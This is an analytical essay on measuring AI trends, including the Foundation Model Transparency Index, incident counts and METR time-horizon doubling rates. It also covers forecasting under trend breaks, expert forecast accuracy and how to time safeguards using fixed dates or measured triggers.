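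It is hard to tell which happened because companies publish little usage data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of 13 AI developers gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model. User counts are easier to find but are a poor substitute, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone whose agents work all day, even though the second person's use has far more opportunities to go wrong.

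Stanford HAI also reports the share of surveyed organisations reporting an AI incident, which was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

A government that wants to know how many victims need help should look at the total, even if it is growing only because people use AI more. Judging whether a typical use of AI has become safer requires the rate.

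### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models, such as the size of the training data or who tested the model for risks. Companies receive one point for each indicator they satisfy, out of 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Wan et al. and Stanford HAI interpret this as a decline in transparency after an improvement, but the method changed in both 2024 and 2025.

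| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that submitted a report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers collected public information themselves. For the 2024 index, they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts that had not been public before. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found gains in all three parts of the index, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the 21-point rise in scores to the change in method.

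The rise did mean that the public learned more. Several companies stated for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. But some of the gains came from companies stating simple facts, such as that they had not used human labour to create training data. They might have been just as willing to say so in 2023 if someone had asked.

The fall in 2025 has at least four possible causes: new indicators, new companies, missing reports and less openness.

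*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adapt the indicators as AI changed. Some indicators have since become stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. It now has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained for after pre-training. Other indicators became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each type of data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all of the new requirements. IBM gained at least 10 points, since no company scored above 85 in 2024.

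The set of companies also changed. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, among others, for the first time. Group averages in the paper imply that these three averaged about 25 and the other ten about 46, so adding the three explains about 5 of the 17 points by which the overall average fell.

Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for public information about them. The same group averages imply a score of about 55 for companies that submitted reports and about 24 for those that did not. Secretive companies are less likely to take part, which explains some of this gap. But taking part can also raise a company's score, because the company can point to information the researchers missed or publish something new. After the first round of scoring in 2025, companies' responses raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

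The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from companies in both editions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic did not submit reports in 2025, so missing information may explain part of their losses. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their losses must have another cause, possibly the new indicators.

Some changes do not depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the 14 companies that submitted reports in 2024, only seven did so again in 2025, and no new companies submitted one. Some of the other seven may have stopped developing such models, but any that refused to report became less transparent. AI companies as a group therefore probably became less open, though the fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much.

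### Four checks

**A fixed panel.** Researchers can follow the same people or companies over time so that newcomers don't change the average. Five of the large companies above (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in all three editions of the transparency index. Their scores fell by an average of 11 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with 17 for the whole index. METR could treat its ten returning developers as a similar panel by comparing their new result with the old result for the same ten. It also wants to repeat its survey with the same participants, which would show whether the gains they report in 2027 match the ones they predicted. A fixed list of news sources would do the same for incident counts. Panels become outdated, however. One chosen in 2023 would leave out DeepSeek and xAI, so it is best to publish both the panel average and the overall average.

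**Old and new definitions side by side.** When researchers change a definition, they can apply both versions to the same year. Suppose they had also scored the 2025 companies on the 2024 indicators and obtained an average of 52. The fall from 58 to 52 would then come from changes in the companies and the available information, and the fall from 52 to 41 from the new indicators. Scoring everything twice takes a lot of work, but a small comparison using the nine unchanged indicators would take much less. The AI Incident Database could also publish its count with and without the cases from a special search, and METR could run a few tasks under both its old and new trial designs.

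Incident counts need a denominator that measures use, ideally a separate one for each type of system, since an hour of a chatbot's work and an hour of a self-driving car's carry different risks. In the productivity trials, the denominator is the time tasks take without AI, which is becoming hard to measure because developers avoid working without it. For the transparency index, one useful denominator is the number of companies the researchers contacted. In 2024, 14 of 19 companies (74%) submitted a report, and in 2025, 7 of 23 (30%) did. This comparison does not depend on the index's indicators, although the researchers contacted different companies in the two years.

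The tasks that METR's new developers held back are unlikely to explain by themselves why the measured effect of AI on working time changed from +19% to −4%. Suppose those tasks would have made up a fifth of the developers' working time without AI. If AI saved 90% of the time on them, as in the example of 2 hours instead of 20, the overall effect would be −21%. If AI made no difference to them, it would be −3%. For the true effect to have remained at +19%, AI would have had to more than double the time they took. The developers held these tasks back because they expected AI to help, and although they had been wrong about AI before, they had not been wrong by nearly that much. Chance and the different mix of projects could still have contributed to the change.

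The same calculation leaves much more doubt about the trend in incidents. The database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, but suppose we know only that it recorded between 10% and 30% of incidents in each year. If the share recorded rose from 10% to 30%, the true number of incidents fell by 48%. If the share fell from 30% to 10%, the true number more than quadrupled. To conclude from the count that incidents increased, researchers would have to show that the share recorded grew by a factor of less than 1.55.

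## Why long extrapolations fail, and when they work

Careful counting makes past data more reliable, but extending the trend several years ahead adds two problems. The estimated slope is never exactly right, and the resulting error grows with the length of the forecast. A longer forecast also leaves more time for the trend to break before the forecast date.

### A small error in slope grows

Suppose two forecasters agree on today's time horizon. One expects it to double every 207 days, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. The other expects it to double every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. After *t* days, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2^(*t*/89 − *t*/207).

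| Time ahead | Growth at 207 days per doubling | Growth at 89 days per doubling | Ratio of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4-fold (1.76 doublings) | 17-fold (4.10 doublings) | 5 |
| 2 years | 12-fold (3.53 doublings) | 295-fold (8.20 doublings) | 26 |
| 3 years | 39-fold (5.29 doublings) | 5,050-fold (12.30 doublings) | 129 |

An error in level, by contrast, stays constant in percentage terms. If today's value is 20% too high, the forecast for any later date is also 20% too high.

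Forecasts of dates differ less than forecasts of values. Growth from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes seven doublings, which is 4.0 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one. The ratio between the two waiting times is 207/89, or 2.3, however distant the target.

Forecasters can disagree this much even without a break, because a slope estimated from noisy data has a margin of error. Epoch AI's interval for the ECI's recent slope runs from 13 to 18 points a year. After three years, forecasts based on the two ends differ by 15 points, which is an eightfold difference in time horizon if each doubling of the horizon equals 5 points.

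Ho and colleagues forecast three years ahead from the average slope of their whole series, 0.55 capability units a year, which adds 1.65 units by October 2028. The slope they found after April 2024, 0.689, would add 2.07 units, and the slope before that date, 0.352, would add 1.06. They call their forecast naive because it leaves out what drives the trend, and the trend might slow down, or speed up if AI contributes to AI research.

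### Breaks accumulate

If breaks arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With one break every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and the chance that a trend continues without a break is 61% over one year, 37% over two, 22% over three and 8% over five.

The rate of one break every two years is only an illustration. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to choose many indicators before knowing whether their trends had broken, search them all with the same method, correct for false alarms and missed breaks, and divide the number of breaks by the total years of data. Counting only well-known breaks would give too high a rate, since people seldom write about a trend that continued.

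A single data series is weak evidence of how often trends break. The ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025 contain one suspected break in four years. If breaks are random, one break in four years is compatible with average rates from one every 158 years to one every nine months. Twenty breaks in 40 years of data, for example from ten indicators observed for four years each, would narrow the range to one every 1.3 to 3.3 years. The true uncertainty would be larger, because one new training method can change the trends in several indicators at once.

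Slope changes cause larger errors in long forecasts than level shifts do. A level shift of 3 points adds 3 points to the error at every later date, while a slope change of 3 points a year adds 3 points after one year and 12 after four. If upward and downward changes are equally likely, the typical error from accumulated level shifts grows with the square root of time, so it is twice as large in a four-year forecast as in a one-year forecast. The typical error from accumulated slope changes grows with time to the power 1.5, so it is eight times as large.

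### Restarting from the latest measurement

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry attribute most forecast failures to shifts in level or trend that the model leaves out. A model can omit important causes and still forecast about as well as it fitted the past, as long as those causes keep varying around the same averages. But when an average shifts, even a model that fitted the past perfectly will keep missing in the same direction.

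One remedy is to restart the forecast from the latest measurement. The table uses two invented series introduced earlier, one with a level shift (10, 12, 14, 24, 26, 28) and one with a slope change (10, 12, 14, 19, 24, 29). For the last three values in each series, it shows how far each method's one-step-ahead forecast falls short of the actual value.

| Forecasting method | Level shift | Slope change |
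|---|---|---|
| Extend the old line | 8, 8, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Latest value plus the old step of 2 | 8, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Latest value plus the latest step | 8, −8, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

No method predicts the break itself. After a level shift, a forecast that starts from the latest value is accurate again immediately, while one that extends the old line stays wrong. After a slope change, the forecaster must also update the step, the change added each period. But a forecaster who updates the step after a level shift mistakes the jump for a new pace and overshoots by 8.

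Clements, Hendry and a colleague tested such methods on British data. Standard models fitted to economic growth up to 2007 made large errors in the recession that followed, but the same models avoided significant failure when their forecasts were adjusted for their latest error. The adjustment did not improve forecasts of unemployment, which changed much less than the fall in output would have suggested.

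Restarting a forecast from recent data adds noise to it. If the old line is known exactly and has not broken, its typical miss equals the noise in one measurement. Starting from the latest value raises the typical miss to 1.4 times that amount, because the forecast then includes the noise in that value too. Using the latest step as well raises it to 2.4 times the noise in one measurement.

The starting value matters for forecasts from METR's series because the newest values are the least certain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and a forecast restarted from the upper end would stay 13 times higher than one restarted from the lower end. At 89 days per doubling, that gap equals 11 months of progress.

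A compromise is to correct the line by only part of the latest miss. Correcting by half of each miss would turn the misses of 8, 8, 8 into 8, 4, 2. If the trend didn't break, this would increase the typical miss by only about 15%.

### How much of the past to use

Forecasters also have to decide how far back their data should go. A shorter window adapts more quickly to a break, so its slope is less likely to be out of date, but the slope is noisier. Trend lines lose precision especially fast as the window shrinks. With evenly spaced measurements, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large.

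Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all data from before the last break, as is usually advised, can make forecasts worse. Older data bias the estimate towards the old pace, but they also reduce its noise, and the reduction in noise can improve the forecast more than the bias harms it.

Suppose a forecaster wants the average step after a break and has four steps since then. The noise in each step is independent, with a standard deviation of 4. If the average step changed by δ and the forecaster adds *v* steps from before the break, the expected squared error is

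(*v*/(*v* + 4))² · δ² + 16/(*v* + 4)

The first term is the bias from old data, and the second is the remaining noise.

| Old steps included | Error after a small break (δ = 2) | Error after a large break (δ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 21.3 |

After the small break, adding four old steps reduces the error by a quarter. After the large break, adding any old data makes the estimate worse. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, when there are few measurements since the break, or when the old measurements were less noisy than the new ones. The last two conditions describe METR's series well.

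In practice, nobody knows exactly when a break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several methods, running 5,000 simulations of each situation they considered. A method that calculated the ideal amount of old data to include usually did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break, because errors in the estimated date and size made the calculation less reliable. Dropping the old data worked well after large breaks, but after small ones it was better to average the forecasts from many windows of data without estimating a date. When there was no break, averaging reduced accuracy by only two or three percent.

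METR's three windows give doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days. Averaging the three growth rates gives a doubling time of 125 days, about four months, which is a reasonable starting point for someone who does not know which window is right. However, three overlapping windows are far fewer than Pesaran and Timmermann had in mind.

An estimate from a short window of data can also be right before there is strong evidence for it. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024. Only six data points supported that estimate, so keeping the seven-month figure was defensible, but later data matched the shorter doubling time.

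### One S-curve after another

Long exponential trends can consist of many shorter S-curves. A new method improves results slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as developers exhaust its potential. By then another method may have taken over. Around 2024, for example, post-training began to improve results more than further pre-training did.

Suppose each new method eventually improves an indicator tenfold and then stops helping. If a new method arrives every two years, the indicator doubles every 7.2 months on average, even though no single method sustains that growth for long. If the next method takes three years to arrive, the average doubling time over those three years rises to 10.8 months.

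A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the current method's progress may predict a ceiling that the next method removes, as happened within months to the simple sigmoid fitted to METR's series. Extending the long trend carries the opposite risk, because it assumes that the next method will arrive on time, and past results contain no information about a method that nobody has developed yet. The long trend deserves more confidence if many methods have already replaced one another on schedule. If there have been only two or three replacements, the trend may have continued partly by luck.

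### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop measuring what it used to measure. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this kind in AI benchmarks: models approach the highest possible score, test questions leak into the training data, and developers optimise for the test rather than the underlying ability.

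Training aimed at a test can make scores rise faster, and the trend can then slow when developers switch to another test. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year, of which 6 come from better general ability and 4 from training aimed at the test. If developers then switch to another test, the old score rises by only 6 points a year, even though general ability is improving as fast as before. A forecaster who looked only at the score would have overestimated how fast general ability was improving before the switch, and would then have mistaken the switch for a slowdown in general ability.

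### Trend lines against human judgement

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, so despite the problems with trend lines, expert forecasts are not clearly a better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions made in 2022 by 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology.

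The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes a newer survey in which experts forecast AI performance on a set of very hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

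The size of that miss is less certain than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the number that at least one model could solve grew only from three to five.

These results show that forecasts based on judgement were too low, but they do not compare those forecasts directly with a trend line. A rough comparison is possible using the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Extending the old, slow trend of doubling every 207 days from that date would give 3.5 hours, close to the experts' median,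 while doubling every 89 days would give 11 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra explains that her forecast of 14 January 2026 started from the long-run trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have become faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and she now thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed over 100.

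Most of the change comes from the choice of trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every 89 days gives about 110 hours.

METR's November update provides an early check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Extrapolating the 89-day trend to early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, gives 44 hours, while the 207-day trend gives 12. If a work week means 40 hours, the faster trend was nearly right and Cotra's first median was too low. Her later guess could still be too high, since doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September would give about 85 hours at the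 end of the year. This is a rough test, because the work-week figure is approximate, second-hand and based on a new set of tasks.

A simple trend does not always beat judgement. Extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time of training compute led to a very large overestimate. When Anthropic sped up, a straight line would have predicted no acceleration. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That was too low if METR's estimate of about 2 times is right, but it was closer than the straight line.

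A trend can also hold on a benchmark but mislead about work outside it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam credits some forecasters with stunning accuracy but argues that one influential scenario overestimated more than 100-fold the length of real research tasks AI could do. He notes that this gap is only seven doublings. If it stayed constant, AI would reach any given task length in real work about 1.7 years after reaching it on the benchmark with a doubling time of 89 days, or four years after with a doubling time of 207 days. If the gap is growing, as he argues, the delay would keep getting longer.

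A break in a trend can make it steeper or flatter, and METR's series and the ECI both became steeper in 2024. A forecaster who suspects a break but has no evidence about its direction should therefore keep the trend as the central forecast and widen the range around it. Predicting a slowdown requires a specific reason, such as a budget that cannot keep growing.

### A forecast with three branches

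Forecasters can account for possible breaks by mixing several trends and stating the weight of each. The example below forecasts the 50% time horizon from a starting value of 40 hours.

- With 50% probability, it keeps doubling every 3.6 months.
- With 20% probability, the pace doubles, so each doubling takes 1.8 months. This would happen if the whole frontier sped up about as much as METR believes Anthropic has.
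- With 30% probability, growth returns to one doubling every seven months.

These weights are invented. Each branch also needs a margin of error, so the example uses a standard deviation of one doubling, which is close to what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies.

| Time ahead | Slower branch | Continued trend | Faster branch | Middle 80% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54 hours | 71 hours | 127 hours | 28 to 195 hours |
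| 1 year | 131 hours | 403 hours | 4,100 hours | 92 to 4,100 hours |
| 2 years | 431 hours | 4,100 hours | 413,000 hours | 320 to 413,000 hours |

The upper end of the range is 7 times the lower end after three months, 44 times after one year and about 1,300 times after two. At three months most of the width comes from measurement error, and at two years almost all of it comes from not knowing which branch is right.

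The highest numbers are not believable as measurements, because 413,000 hours is more than 200 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Cotra doubts that even time horizons of several weeks will mean much, because people usually divide long projects into shorter tasks. If AI systems could divide projects well, an AI able to complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its measured time horizon would rise sharply. She expects this to only partly work, since dividing up a six-month project might take two months.

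The mixture is more useful for questions about thresholds. The chance that the time horizon exceeds 160 hours, about a month of work, is 15% after three months, 40% after six and 77% after a year. These estimates are also less sensitive to the weights. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from the faster branch to the continued trend lowers the one-year chance only from 77% to 76%, but cuts the upper end of the one-year range from 4,100 hours to about 1,700.

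The probabilities of the branches should change as results arrive. Suppose the measured value after three months is 127 hours, exactly on the faster branch. Measurement error is so large that this would raise the probability of that branch only from 20% to about 29%. A value exactly on the faster branch after a full year would raise the probability to 99%, if METR still had tasks long enough to measure that value.

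### Fixed dates and measured triggers

The same uncertainty affects plans. Suppose a developer needs new safeguards before the time horizon reaches 160 hours, and preparing them takes three months. It can set a fixed date for having them ready or start work when the measured time horizon passes a chosen threshold.

| | Slower branch | Continued trend | Faster branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon reaches 160 hours | Month 14.0 | Month 7.2 | Month 3.6 |
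| Safeguards ready, fixed date | Month 6.0 | Month 6.0 | Month 6.0 |
| Safeguards ready, trigger at 80 hours | Month 10.0 | Month 6.6 | Month 4.8 |
| Safeguards ready, trigger at 50 hours | Month 5.3 | Month 4.2 | Month 3.6 |

The fixed date is 2.4 months too late in the faster branch and eight months earlier than necessary in the slower one. The 80-hour trigger comes sooner when growth is faster, but it is still too late in the faster branch because faster growth also shortens the time between the trigger and the danger. Only the 50-hour trigger is early enough in all three branches, and just barely in the faster one. A developer should therefore set the trigger for the fastest growth it takes seriously, even though in the slower branch the safeguards will be ready long before they are needed.

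A trigger such as Anthropic's threshold at twice the old pace also depends on a timely and accurate measurement. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, as Rodriguez notes, and its estimate still leaves open whether the pace has doubled. In the faster branch, the time horizon would grow about 2.6-fold in 11 weeks. A company that wants to avoid a trigger has a reason to influence the measurement, which is an argument for leaving it to outsiders.

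A plan can require safeguards when a measurement passes a set threshold or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. The date still applies if the tests run out of hard tasks or the company stops sharing its results.
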